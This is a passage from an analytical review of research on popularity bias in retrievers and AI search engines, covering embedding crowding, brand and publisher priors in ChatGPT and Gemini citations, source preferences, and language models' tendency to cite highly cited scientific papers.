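Fame affects the formula only indirectly, through the assumption that documents are distributed in the same way as people's interests, so that popular subjects have more pages. This assumption is plausible for the web, but less so for an encyclopedia, where a rare moss and a common one may have one article each.

The formula also implies that pages in the most crowded areas, which cover popular subjects, are the hardest to rank first. Ashrafi and Roth reply that someone with a popular question will usually get another page that serves just as well. That seems right, and it narrows the risk to obscure subjects that resemble popular ones. If nothing similar exists, an obscure subject's page should be easy to find.

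Assuming a single correct page per question is reasonable for obscure subjects. When a question has several correct pages, the paper shows that the collapse still happens, only later, because it depends on the distance to the nearest correct page.

The assumption of independent scatter is harder to defend, since real documents form clusters. Ashrafi and Roth argue that clustering makes the problem worse, and in their simulation it lowered the critical number from about 200,000 documents to about 5,000. But the comparison is unfair because the average document was 72 times as likely to get in the way in the clustered version. Each document had a 0.005% chance in the unclustered version. In the clustered version, 30% of the clusters were close to the question and their documents had a 1.2% chance, for an overall average of 0.36%. That difference alone would lower the critical number to about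 2,800. If the average stayed the same, clustering would raise the average probability of success in the basic formula, because questions in the gaps between clusters would gain more than those inside clusters lose. It would also make outcomes more unequal, which may matter more for obscure subjects.

The researchers also tested the theory on real data. They kept a small group of items fixed, added more and more similar items, and measured how often the nearest neighbour was still a correct one.

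| Fixed group | Competing items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs of duplicate questions from Quora | up to about 200,000 other questions | below 0.6 |
| 50 film noir plots | about 2,000 action, thriller and crime plots | below 0.2 |
| 100 posts about Mac hardware | 15,000 posts on other topics | about 0.2 |
| 50 photos of otters | about 12,000 photos of other mammals | below 0.3 |

All four started close to 1, so crowding does have an effect. But the Quora decline looks gradual. If the probability of success is 0.6 with 200,000 competitors, the formula for first place gives 0.94 with 25,000, with no threshold in between. Some of the failures may also be harmless, since a noir plot can reasonably resemble a crime film, and two Quora questions can mean the same thing without being labelled duplicates.

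More importantly, the experiments have no control group. Adding thousands of similar items would make any fixed set of documents harder to find, famous or not. To show a bias against minority subjects, the researchers would have to track the majority's questions as the collection grows and count how many of those users still get a useful page.

EntityQuestions suggests that crowding depends as much on the retriever as on the number of documents. Retraining DPR spread out the birthplace passages and nearly tripled its score on them, without changing the size of the collection. In the formula's terms, retraining reduced the number of other passages inside the ball.

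### Adding context to the entries that retrievers miss

Because Taghavi and colleagues could predict which subjects a retriever would miss, they could try to fix the problem before anyone searched. Their method, ARGUS, runs when a company builds its index:

1. A program finds the names in each document.
2. The prediction model estimates the RPS of each name, and ARGUS flags those below 0.3.
3. A BM25 search on each flagged name fetches two opening paragraphs from Wikipedia.
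4. ARGUS either adds a copy of the document for each fetched paragraph, with the paragraph attached, or has a language model write one new version with short explanations in brackets. The original stays in the index.

The researchers tested eight retrievers on three sets of difficult searches, BRIGHT, ImpliRet and RAR-b. They measured nDCG on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means relevant documents rank nearer the top. Attaching paragraphs raised the average score by 3.4 points on BRIGHT, 6.8 on ImpliRet and 1.7 on RAR-b. Rewriting raised it by 2.4, 2.2 and 1.8 points. These gains are sizeable because many of the starting scores were between 5 and 20.

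The choice of added text clearly matters. With the retriever BGE-M3 on ImpliRet, adding random Wikipedia paragraphs raised the score only from 21.1 to 21.7, while ARGUS raised it to 36.2. It is less clear that predicting the blind spots matters as much. Adding context for every name, flagged or not, gave 31.4 in one of the paper's tables and 33.5 in another. On BRIGHT, ARGUS flagged 95% of the names for BGE-M3, so it was already close to adding context for every name.

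The larger gains also need a much larger index. With BGE-M3, there were 2.4 flagged names per ImpliRet document, and adding two copies for each name makes the index almost six times as big. When the researchers limited the extra copies to 20% of the original number of documents, the score rose only to 21.8. Replacing each document with a single rewritten version, which kept the index the same size, gave a score of 23.7.

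A more basic weakness for little-known subjects is that the method can only explain a name if Wikipedia has something about it, which leaves out most small businesses and private people. It also looks up the name by word matching, the approach that most often confused obscure people with famous namesakes in Chen and colleagues' test. A document about Abe Lincoln the trombonist could have a paragraph about the president attached to it. The three test sets don't sort their questions by how well known the subject is, so the reported gains can't show whether such mix-ups happen often.

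### Changing the pooling or the scores

Madhu and colleagues address hubs by changing how a passage's words are pooled into one embedding. Averaging the words pulls the embedding towards the centre, where hubs form. Their method, the Outward Einstein Midpoint, gives more weight to words far from the centre. In their model these tend to be the specific words, since general concepts lie near the centre.

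In the same hyperbolic model, the new pooling scored 56.4 on MTEB, a broad test of embeddings, while the summary token scored 49.3 and plain averaging scored 47.1. The ordinary model scored 54.1. When the retrievers supplied passages to a language model, its answers scored an average of 0.77 for how well they addressed the question with the hyperbolic model, up from 0.65 with the ordinary one. Encoding and searching took 48% longer.

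But their explanation for the hubs is incomplete. The mathematics shows that averaging pulls embeddings inwards, but the worst hubs came from the summary token, which involves no averaging of this kind. The comparison with the ordinary model also changes both the geometry and the pooling, so it can't show how much the pooling contributed.

The test most relevant to niche pages used medical abstracts. The retriever had to find a specific abstract among others from the same branch of a medical classification, including more general ones. The hyperbolic model ranked the right abstract first for 96.3% of queries, compared with 81.0% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model ranked an abstract from one level higher in the classification first in 7% of cases, compared with 1.7% for the hyperbolic model. This improvement should help small specialist sites because their pages often compete with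 general ones, although specific subjects aren't always obscure.

Another option is to correct the scores without changing the embeddings. *MINER* does this with CSLS, which lowers the score of any item that is close to many others. This cut the skewness from 2.35 to 1.80 and the share of images that never appeared from 1.6% to 0.4%. The most frequent image still appeared in 182 lists, down from 212, so the correction helped neglected images more than it reduced the dominance of the most frequent one.

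## Whether language models favour names they already know

Retrievers mostly compare texts, but a language model has also learned in training which companies and publishers exist and what people think of them. This prior knowledge, or "prior", can affect citations both when the model writes the searches and when it chooses among the pages that come back. Chen and Koudas studied its effect at both steps.

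### Ninety days of answers

From 24 June to 21 September 2026, Chen and Koudas sent their questions about home internet to three engines once a day through the companies' APIs. They used small models: GPT-5.4 nano for ChatGPT, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for Gemini, and Sonar for Perplexity. The 143,249 answers contained 396,188 citations. ChatGPT cited two pages per answer on average, and 64% of its citations went to internet providers' own websites. Gemini cited an average of ten pages, mostly on other sites, and Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers.

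A page on a famous website may collect citations because of the website, whatever the page contains. To remove this effect, the researchers compared each page only with other pages of the same website:

log₂(1 + citations) = level of the website + effects of the page's features + remainder

Comparing pages within the same website controls for everything those pages share, including the site's fame. If a gardening magazine's pages average 40 citations and a nursery's average four, the comparison leaves out that gap and uses only differences within each site, such as one magazine page getting 60 citations and another getting 20.

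The method's results contradicted some common advice. Across websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations, but within websites they had 3.4% fewer, a difference that could be chance. Such blocks appeared on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% in the least-cited quarter, so the 18.1% difference reflected the success of the websites that used them. Matching the questions people ask did help. Pages whose titles matched them one standard deviation better had 14.1% more citations.

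Differences between websites accounted for only 13% of the variation in citations. This is weak evidence that a website's fame hardly matters, because the analysis covered only pages with at least two citations and so left out the obscure sites that the engines never cited.

The researchers also compared websites by five measures of authority, including Tranco rank. A website one standard deviation more authoritative had 21–30% more citations, but 5–8% fewer once they controlled for the number of its pages that the engines cited. They conclude that authoritative websites have more cited pages, not more citations per page. This could still be popularity bias, because an engine can favour a famous website by citing more of its pages.

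### Replaying the searches

The collected answers don't show which pages an engine found and rejected, so Chen and Koudas sent the questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini models again, 13 times up to 7 October, and recorded the searches. For ChatGPT, they also got the ranked list of pages that each search call returned.

ChatGPT cited only pages that its own searches had returned, mostly those near the top of these lists. In a statistical model of which pages it chose from each list, rank alone explained 26.8% of the choice. Adding the page's features and how well it matched the searches raised this to only 32.5%.

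At equal rank, pages from popular websites were not always more likely to be cited. Reddit is one of the world's most popular websites, but its threads had 0.30 times the odds of a citation, while pages from the brands' own websites had 1.71 times the odds.

The replay took place after the 90-day collection, and search results change over time. It explained 42% of the variation between pages of the same website in the last days of the collection but only 14% in the first two weeks, so any snapshot of what an engine retrieves goes out of date within weeks.

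### The prior at each step

The researchers measured each model's prior by turning search off and listing the brands and websites it recommended for a question. The table compares how ChatGPT treated names on its list with how it treated other names.

| Step | Known to the model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a brand to its searches | 67% of cases | 11% for other brands |
| Place in the retrieved list | 1.38 times higher | other websites |
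| Citing a page at equal rank | 1.60 times the odds | other websites |
| Share of all citations | 47% to known websites | 25% using the list for another question |
| Naming a brand in the answer | 5.8 times the odds | other brands with equal support from cited pages |

The 25% in the fourth row is a baseline. The same few internet providers come up in most of these questions, so a quarter of the citations would match even a list made for a different question. The prior for the right question raises the match rate by 22 percentage points.

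ChatGPT also names brands that none of its cited pages mention. This happened in 46% of the cases where it named a brand that was not in the question. Some of these mentions may still come from search, because the model consults far more pages than it cites. But the last row of the table suggests that memory matters too.

So a well-known brand has two routes into an answer, while an unknown one can get in only through search. This is only an association, though, because known brands also have more pages and links, and Chen and Koudas did not test whether changing what a model knew would change its citations. They describe the full chain, from prior knowledge to search to citation, as a hypothesis.

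### Hiding the names

Experiments on the final step come closer to showing cause. Chen and Koudas built 60 sets of evidence, each with a real question, profiles of five products and one outside excerpt about each. The models had to choose their top three products. The researchers showed or hid the brand names and, separately, the publisher names, while keeping the facts, wording and order the same.

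Because models' answers vary between runs, the researchers compared the effect of showing names with the change between two runs of the same prompt. Showing brand names changed the products' top-three rates 2.1 times as much as rerunning the prompt did for ChatGPT, and 3.3 times as much for Gemini. Showing publisher names changed them 1.3 times as much for ChatGPT and 1.6 times as much for Gemini.

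Chen and Koudas conclude that publisher names hardly matter. Their ratios allow a rougher but more generous reading. If names and chance move the rates independently, their squares add up, so a ratio of *r* means:

effect of the names = √(*r*² − 1) × ordinary variation

For ChatGPT, this gives 1.85 for brands and 0.83 for publishers. For Gemini, it gives 3.14 and 1.25. Publisher names would then have 40–45% of the effect of brand names.

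Being well known was not always an advantage. When ChatGPT could see the names, the cable company Spectrum appeared in its top three 33 percentage points less often, while Google Fiber gained 12 points and Loopio, a small software vendor, gained 16. The questions were about fibre internet, so the model may have ranked Spectrum lower because it is a cable provider. The effect of a name depends on how favourably the model rates the brand, not on fame alone.

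In another version, the models still favoured some names even though the prompt told them that the names were random and carried no information. The same profile reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another, a gap of 41 percentage points. The gap for Gemini was 18 points.

Fame seems to help most when the alternatives are completely unknown. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) showed a model ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and description. Nine had invented brand names, and the model chose the one real brand. But products are rarely this alike, and the result is stronger evidence that a name can break a tie than that it can beat a better product.

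### A market the models barely know

Chen and Koudas repeated the study with 55 questions about software that architecture, engineering and construction firms use to write proposals, which is sold by small vendors. Without search, ChatGPT's model named the tracked vendors in answer to 2–16% of the questions, compared with 61–72% for the large internet providers.

In this market, ChatGPT could not rely on memory and seldom included a brand in its first searches. It learned vendors' names from the results and then searched again. A cited third-party page that named a vendor multiplied the odds that ChatGPT would name that vendor by 39.7, compared with 4.2 for internet providers. An unknown vendor therefore depends on a third party writing about it and on ChatGPT finding that page.

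Search also made the rankings more consistent. When ChatGPT ranked the niche vendors twice from memory, the agreement between the two rankings was 0.36, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With search, it was 0.59.

Prominent websites showed no sign of doing better here. Websites with one standard deviation more authority received 1.3% fewer citations per page, compared with 12.1% more in the internet market. This suggests that prominence is an advantage only in markets that have famous websites.

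How familiar a vendor is also varies between models. Gemini's models named the tracked vendors for 60–96% of the questions.

These results may not hold for larger models, which may know far more vendors than the small ones tested. The researchers could not replay Perplexity's searches. Their questions were all in English and about the US market, and were written for clients of a monitoring platform the researchers run. In the second market, which is small, retrieval explained 30% of the variation between pages of a website and page features explained 10%, a difference that could be chance.

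### Whose word a model takes when sources disagree

The masked-name experiment gave the models sources that did not contradict each other. The publisher may matter more when two sources disagree and the model has to choose between them.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with 13 open-weight models, whose internal numbers researchers can inspect. They took invented people, places and products and made 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact, such as a person's date of birth. They attributed each table to a made-up source and measured how this changed the model's probability of choosing one answer:

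source preference = *P*(answer A | sources shown) − *P*(answer A | no sources shown)

If a model gives answer A a 50% probability without sources and 70% when A is attributed to a newspaper and answer B to a social media user, its preference for the newspaper is 0.20. Showing the tables in both orders cancelled out any tendency to choose the first.

The 13 models generally favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. All 13 also tended to favour the newspaper with the higher circulation and the account with more followers.

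The models could not have known any of the names, so this is a bias towards popularity itself. They had apparently learned that popular sources are more trustworthy. That isn't unreasonable without other evidence, but real pages usually give more evidence than a table and a circulation figure. The researchers also made the models choose, but when they added the option "Can't be answered", 11 models still ranked the types of source in the same way.

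Models could reverse these preferences and switch to a less credible source when it repeated its claim. This might matter for well-known subjects, since many sites copy the same story. An unreliable source could also gain an advantage by repeating itself.

However, popularity figures don't affect models consistently. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of articles with the same meaning but different sources and asked which had higher journalistic standards. When the researchers described outlets only by their number of followers, some models preferred outlets with more followers and others preferred those with fewer. These preferences probably depend on how researchers ask the question.

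With real names, the larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to agree on the ranking. The preferences also depended on the subject: one model chose the electronics shop Best Buy as a seller 97% of the time for electronics but only 51% for groceries. This looks more like a judgement of expertise than a general preference for well-known names.

### Political news under swapped names

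Real news articles give a model more to judge than Schuster and colleagues' tables did. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, paired 1,340 questions about events of 2024 with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Human judges found the two articles equally relevant in 94% of a sample of 50. The researchers had five models answer with citations and calculated:

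citation preference index = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100%

An index of 0 means an even split. The models scored between 5.0 and 10.6, so all of them cited left-leaning outlets more than right-leaning ones. Even the highest score is a modest tilt, with 55.3% of citations going left and 44.7% going right.

The outlet's name caused most of the preference. When Dai and colleagues removed the names, the index fell substantially, and when they swapped the names between the two articles, the preference largely followed the names. The models also identified an article's political leaning far better from the outlet's name than from the text. GPT-4o was correct in 99.8% of cases with the name alone and 64% with the text alone.

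Search systems were much less sensitive to the names. BM25 and five embedding retrievers scored between −2.8 and 1.6, and swapping the names changed their scores only a little. This supports treating the retriever and the language model as separate sources of bias. Telling the models to be unbiased increased the bias in nearly all cases.

The result is about political leaning, and the study did not compare outlets by audience. If the left-leaning outlets were also better known, the models could have favoured them for their reputation rather than their politics. Khan and colleagues likewise found that the source influenced models' choice of news articles more than the content did.

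### Why publisher names mattered so little for products

The findings on news seem to conflict with the weak effect of publisher names in Chen and Koudas's experiment, but much of the difference comes from what the studies measured. Chen and Koudas tested whether a publisher's name changed how the model ranked products, not whether the model cited or believed the publisher. A model could trust a well-known magazine more than a blog and still rank the products the same way if both sources were favourable.

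*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found clear preferences in all 12 models it tested as shopping, hotel and literature-search agents. One of them was GPT-5.4 nano, which Chen and Koudas also used, so model size doesn't explain Chen and Koudas's result. Each model searched the real web, read up to ten results and chose one or more. The researchers rotated the order of the results and compared items from different websites that met the same requirements.

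They then gave each website a rating β, where 0 is the average website, and converted it into a preference score:

preference score = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν × exp(β/2))

The number ν sets how often a comparison ends in a tie, where the model chooses both items or neither. With ν = 1, a rating of 0.5 gives a score of 0.165, meaning the model would choose the website's items about 16 percentage points more often than an average website's. Among the most frequent websites, the median score was 15 points for those a model preferred and −18 for those it avoided.

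These preferences could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them. The model chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred website and the better item came from an avoided one. It did so 19% of the time when both websites were neutral, and 2% of the time when the better item came from the preferred website and the worse item from the avoided one.

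Hiding the websites' names weakened the models' preferences, and putting a preferred website's name on an item raised its chances of being chosen, so the names themselves had an effect. But fame alone doesn't explain the preferences. All 12 models preferred Walmart, while only two preferred Target, another large American retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, though they clearly know the name.

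Song and colleagues' explanation may also help explain the conflicting findings about publishers. They found that models prefer websites based on preconceptions when a search result lacks information, and that adding the missing information weakens this preference. Chen and Koudas gave every product a profile of 150 to 195 words covering the same seven fields, so models had less reason to rely on a publisher's reputation. Web search results often contain much less information. If this explanation is right, publishers' names should matter more in real searches than in the masked-name experiment.

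The problem may persist in better models, since Song and colleagues found that newer models in the Qwen and Llama families had stronger preferences than older ones. Models can also act on a preference that the user states. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) found that naming a publisher as a favourite in an agent's stored memory raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. For a right-leaning publisher, the chance rose from 24% to 78% with GPT-6 Astra. People can only name publishers they have heard of, so stored preferences could help well-known publishers even if the model had no preferences of its own.

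### The order of the pages

A model may also seem to prefer a source because of where it appears in the model's input. Chen and Koudas's rotation experiment showed that ChatGPT's model favours sources that come first in its input, while Gemini's does not. ChatGPT's original search ranking still predicted citations after the researchers shuffled the order, so the search had ranked the better sources higher. Position therefore explains part of why ChatGPT cited 43.8% of first-ranked pages but only 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20, and the quality of the match probably explains some of the rest.

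Citations fall less steeply with rank on the ChatGPT website than in the results for GPT-5.4 nano. Jiang and colleagues measured how well a page's position separated cited pages from uncited ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Position scored 0.56 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.62 for GPT-5.5 Instant. Beyond position 15, the two models still cited 24% and 19% of pages, respectively. These rates are higher partly because Jiang and colleagues also counted pages that ChatGPT attaches to a cited source without listing them separately. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the GPT-5.4 nano results overstate how much rank matters in ChatGPT.

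### Human labels and a model's own writing

A model might also favour a source based on whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on questions with one relevant passage among the search results, and labelled each passage as human-written or AI-written. In one version, people had written all the passages and only the labels changed.

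The table shows the precision of the citations, meaning the share that went to the relevant passage.

| Model | Relevant passage labelled human, others AI | Relevant passage labelled AI, others human |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 65.8% |

The pattern was the same when a model had rewritten all the passages, so the label mattered whatever the text's origin. Here too, information about the source changed citations, but the result is not evidence about prominence, and few web pages carry such labels. The models tested are also several generations old.

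Without labels, the evidence for a preference for AI-written text is weaker. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 paraphrase human-written passages. They asked each model to answer questions from two versions of a passage and report which one it had used. Neither model generally preferred its own version, and LLaMA 2 tended to choose the human one.

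There were exceptions. When the models only scored passages for relevance, as a reranker does, LLaMA 2 rated its own version 0.56 points higher out of 5 on Natural Questions. GPT-3.5 also preferred passages that a model had written to fit the question and its answer, choosing them 86% of the time in a sample of 100 from that dataset. Order had a larger effect than authorship, with GPT-3.5 using whichever passage came first in 64% to 69% of cases.

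Google's AI Overviews may favour text that reads like a language model's writing. In *When Content is Goliath and Algorithm is David*, Ma, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared the pages that AI Overviews cited with the top results of ordinary Google search. The cited pages were more predictable, meaning that a language model could more easily guess each next word. Predictability had little effect on ranking in ordinary search. They found the same pattern when they gave pages directly to Gemini, so it seems to come from the model rather than Google's search system.

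A model can favour predictable writing without favouring its own, so this doesn't contradict the null result. A preference for predictable writing doesn't necessarily help prominent publishers either. When the researchers had Gemini polish all the pages first, its answers drew on more websites, which suggests that awkward writing had been keeping some of them out. Models can also strongly prefer some texts when there are no names to recognise. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) found that models from different companies favoured the same scientific papers even when the details that signal prestige were hidden.

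## Which scientific papers language models cite

Popularity bias is easier to study in scientific papers because citation counts are a public measure of each paper's prominence, and human authors have already chosen references for millions of papers. A model can recall references from its training, search for them, or pick them from papers supplied in its input. Fame helps with recall because a model has to reproduce a paper's title to cite it, and a famous paper's title appears in thousands of reference lists.

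### References recalled from memory

In *ChatGPT cites the most-cited articles and journals*, Petiška (2023) made an early claim that ChatGPT favours highly cited work. Petiška asked GPT-4 to name the ten most important branches of environmental science and write an introduction to a review article on each, with 25 references. The references had a median of 1,184.5 citations, but ChatGPT supplied the counts itself, and some are impossible. In environmental engineering, the reported maximum was 1,024 citations, below the reported median of 5,590. The paper also concludes that ChatGPT relies on Google Scholar's counts, but the main evidence is ChatGPT's own explanation, in which it described a database search that it couldn't have run.

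Later researchers checked models' references against databases and compared them with the ones human authors had chosen. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues gave GPT-4 the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers that appeared online after its training data ended. They left out the reference lists and asked it to suggest a paper for every citation. About 64% of the suggestions existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the human authors' references. A gap remained after the researchers controlled for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

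*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 10,000 journal papers from many fields. The researchers gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors and abstract and asked it to suggest as many references as the original contained. About 43% of its suggestions matched a real paper. Of these, roughly 90% were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the rate for human authors.

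Part of this gap could arise because a suggestion counts only if the paper exists, and models probably remember the details of famous papers more accurately. When GPT-4 invented a reference, the paper originally cited there tended to have few citations.

Both teams tested this explanation, and it doesn't seem to be enough. In the machine-learning study, the researchers told GPT-4 which of its references did not exist and asked for real replacements. This raised the share of real references to about 87%, and the new references had nearly the same characteristics as the old ones. In the larger study, the researchers compared GPT-4o's real references with an equal number of the most-cited references from the same paper's human list, and GPT-4o's were still more highly cited.

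GPT-4o's suggestions were about as close in subject to the original paper as the human references, so they weren't random famous papers. But of the suggested papers that exist, only 8.8% appeared in the original paper's reference list, and 28.7% were also suggested for other papers in the sample. A researcher who asks for suggestions may therefore get relevant papers that many other researchers also get.

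### Human authors also cite famous work

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models on subjects in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models produced 69,557 references, and Naser confirmed 40,529 of them in databases. The median citation count of each model's confirmed references ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5 nano, while the median paper in these fields had between 50 and 100 citations. Naser concludes that the models are more likely to retrieve highly cited work.

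The median paper in a field is a poor baseline for this. Suppose a field has 100 papers, of which 90 have 10 citations each and ten have 210 each. The median paper has 10 citations. But the reference lists that produced those counts contain 3,000 citations, and 2,100 of them go to the ten famous papers. A reference picked at random from the lists therefore has a 70% chance of leading to a paper with 210 citations, which is 21 times the median. The general formula is:

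average citations of a randomly chosen reference = (sum of squared citation counts) / (sum of citation counts)

In the example this is 150, compared with 30 for the average paper. Naser's comparison would make human authors look heavily biased, even though their choices created the counts. The models' medians were between about 4 and 23 times the field medians, and ordinary human citing could plausibly produce a gap of that size.

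Some prompts also asked for the "most important and influential papers" on a subject and others for its "most significant recent advances", so a list of average papers would have been a bad answer. The audits by Algaba and colleagues are much better evidence of bias because they used human reference lists as the baseline and did not ask for influential work.

Naser's results suggest that models that invent fewer references may favour famous papers more. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano invented the fewest references (11.4% and 23.3%) and cited papers with the highest median citation counts. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented the most (56.8%), and its median was only 362. Naser instructed the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, and a model that follows this instruction will tend to stick to well-known work. Naser recommends keeping references that at least three models give independently,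 since 95.6% of those were real, compared with 16.5% of those given by only one model. This filter would probably also favour famous papers, because several models are more likely to cite the same paper if it is well known.

*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared citations written by six language models with those written by human authors. The researchers took 1,746 papers from 2025 conferences on language processing, all released after the models' training cutoffs, and hid each sentence that contained a citation. They gave each model the neighbouring sentences, the section heading and details such as the paper's title, and asked it to write a replacement with the same number of references. Another model classified each citation as supporting the paper's argument, contrasting with it, or mentioning the source neutrally.

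Models' bias toward highly cited papers seemed strongest in supporting citations, where they chose papers with up to 4.5 times as many citations as those human authors chose. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, and two models chose papers with fewer citations than people did (0.78 and 0.88 times as many). Contrasting citations made up 11% to 17% of the models' citations, compared with 19% for human authors.

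Human reference lists aren't a neutral baseline either. Using co-authorship links, Liu and colleagues found that 7% to 10% of human citations went to the authors themselves or direct collaborators, compared with less than 1.6% for every model. Researchers probably cite some less famous papers because of these connections, so a model without this human bias will look more biased toward famous papers. But such citations make up at most a tenth of the human total, so they can't explain a severalfold gap in popularity. Liu and colleagues could trace only about a quarter of the human citations through the co-authorship network.

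Other human biases may also be weaker in the papers models recommend. Jiangen He's *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises an audit by Tian and colleagues, who found less bias by ethnicity, gender and country in models' recommendations than in real citations.

### References found by search

Search should reduce the advantage of famous papers but may not remove it. A model can use search to find papers it doesn't remember, but if it writes its own searches, it can also look for papers it already knows, just as ChatGPT's model added familiar brands to its searches in Chen and Koudas's study. Academic search engines may also rank highly cited papers first.

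Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search and found that its citations stayed about as uncritical as before. They conclude that the differences from human authors arise when the model writes, rather than from limited retrieval. This seems right for the tone of citations, but the result is weak evidence about whether models favour famous papers, since a model could find less famous papers and still describe them favourably. The shopping, hotel and literature-search agents that Song and colleagues tested strongly preferred some websites to others, but choosing one publisher's website over another isn't the same as choosing a highly cited paper over an obscure one.

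Evidence from real readers suggests that AI search leads people to less-cited work. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 246 million views and downloads of documents on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. They compared readers arriving from Bing with those arriving from Google, before and after Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023. After the release, Bing readers opened books at a 26.3% higher rate than the comparison with Google would predict. The median age of the documents they opened fell by 0.18 years, and those documents had fewer citations.

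The records show that these readers came from Bing, but not whether they used Bing Chat, so some were probably using ordinary search. Clicking on a paper is also different from citing it. Still, this counts against the idea that AI search mainly sends scientists to classic papers, at least for an early system.

### Choosing from a list of papers

Memory and search both affect which papers a model can consider. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (August 2026) removes these effects by giving the models the papers. Alemohammad and colleagues collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded obscure papers and classics.

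Each prompt gave a model 30 of the papers, drawn at random, and asked for a short review or a position piece that cited at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors' names, reassigned the years at random, and hid the journals and citation counts. They ran 120 prompts on each of eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so each paper appeared about 30 times per model.

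The most-cited tenth of papers, 12 out of 120, received 23.3% to 30.2% of a model's citations. If the same number of citations were chosen at random from the same panels, the most-cited tenth would receive 15.6%, which is more than 10% because luck alone puts some papers ahead. The table also gives the effective number of papers, calculated from the HHI.

| Selector | Share of citations to the top tenth | Effective number of papers | Papers never cited |
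|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.6% | 110 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 83 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 79 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 70 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 65 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.8% | 64 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 68 | 15 |

GPT-5 never cited 19 of the 120 papers (last column). If a model had no fixed preference between papers, the chance that it would never cite a given paper would be about three in 100,000, so even one such paper among the 120 would be very unlikely.

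In pilot runs without the limit of ten citations, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked random. The preference therefore affects which papers a model leaves out when space is short, as it is in most AI answers.

### One preference across three companies

The models mostly favoured the same papers. For each model, the researchers calculated how much more or less often than chance it cited each paper. These scores correlated at 0.65 on average between models, or 0.71 after correcting for noise. Models from the same company were only a little more alike (0.77 to 0.83) than models from different companies (0.63 to 0.70). All eleven models cited the same paper in 2.5% of cases, whereas independent choices would produce this about five times in a million.

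This agreement limits what a user can gain by combining models. Suppose that *L* models have equally strong preferences, with a correlation of *r* between any two of them, and that each writes an equal share of the reference lists. The concentration above chance that remains is roughly:

remaining share of the excess = *r* + (1 − *r*) / *L*

If the models' preferences were unrelated (*r* = 0), an equal mixture of eleven models would have only 9% of a single model's excess. With a correlation of 0.7, it would have 73%. The researchers measured 72%.

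They then searched for the best mixture of models, choosing the weights on half the prompts and testing them on the other half to avoid overstating the improvement. The best mixture used only the three least concentrated models and left about 55% of the average model's excess. The best single model left 60%, so most of the improvement came from dropping the worst models, and combining the others added little.

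### Eight experts, or mostly one

To test whether the models' shared preference reflected good judgement, the researchers gave 53 of the prompts to eight experts in the field, with the same panels and the same limit. The tenth of papers the experts chose most often received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% under random choice on those prompts and 24.5% to 31.9% for the models. The experts only selected papers, without writing a review, but when the models did the same task, their choices remained concentrated.

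Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the models' preference does not reflect the relevance a competent reader would see in the abstracts. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because one expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts. The researchers found that excluding this expert did not change the overall result, but each paper would appear only about three times in the remaining 12 prompts.

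The experts' choices on one half of the prompts also did not predict their choices on the other half. Perhaps all 120 papers are about equally worth citing, which is possible because the researchers excluded obscure and classic papers. Or the main expert may have picked ten plausible abstracts without weighing them closely. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would show that the models are biased. A larger panel of experts who had to write the review would be more convincing.

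### When models cite papers that models wrote

The researchers also repeated the task over twelve rounds with eight OpenAI and Google models. They left out Anthropic's models, which did not keep to the citation limit in later rounds. After each round, the researchers added the 120 texts a model had written to the collection, which grew from 120 papers to 1,440. Panels were still random, so a citation did not make a paper more likely to appear again, as it would under a Matthew effect.

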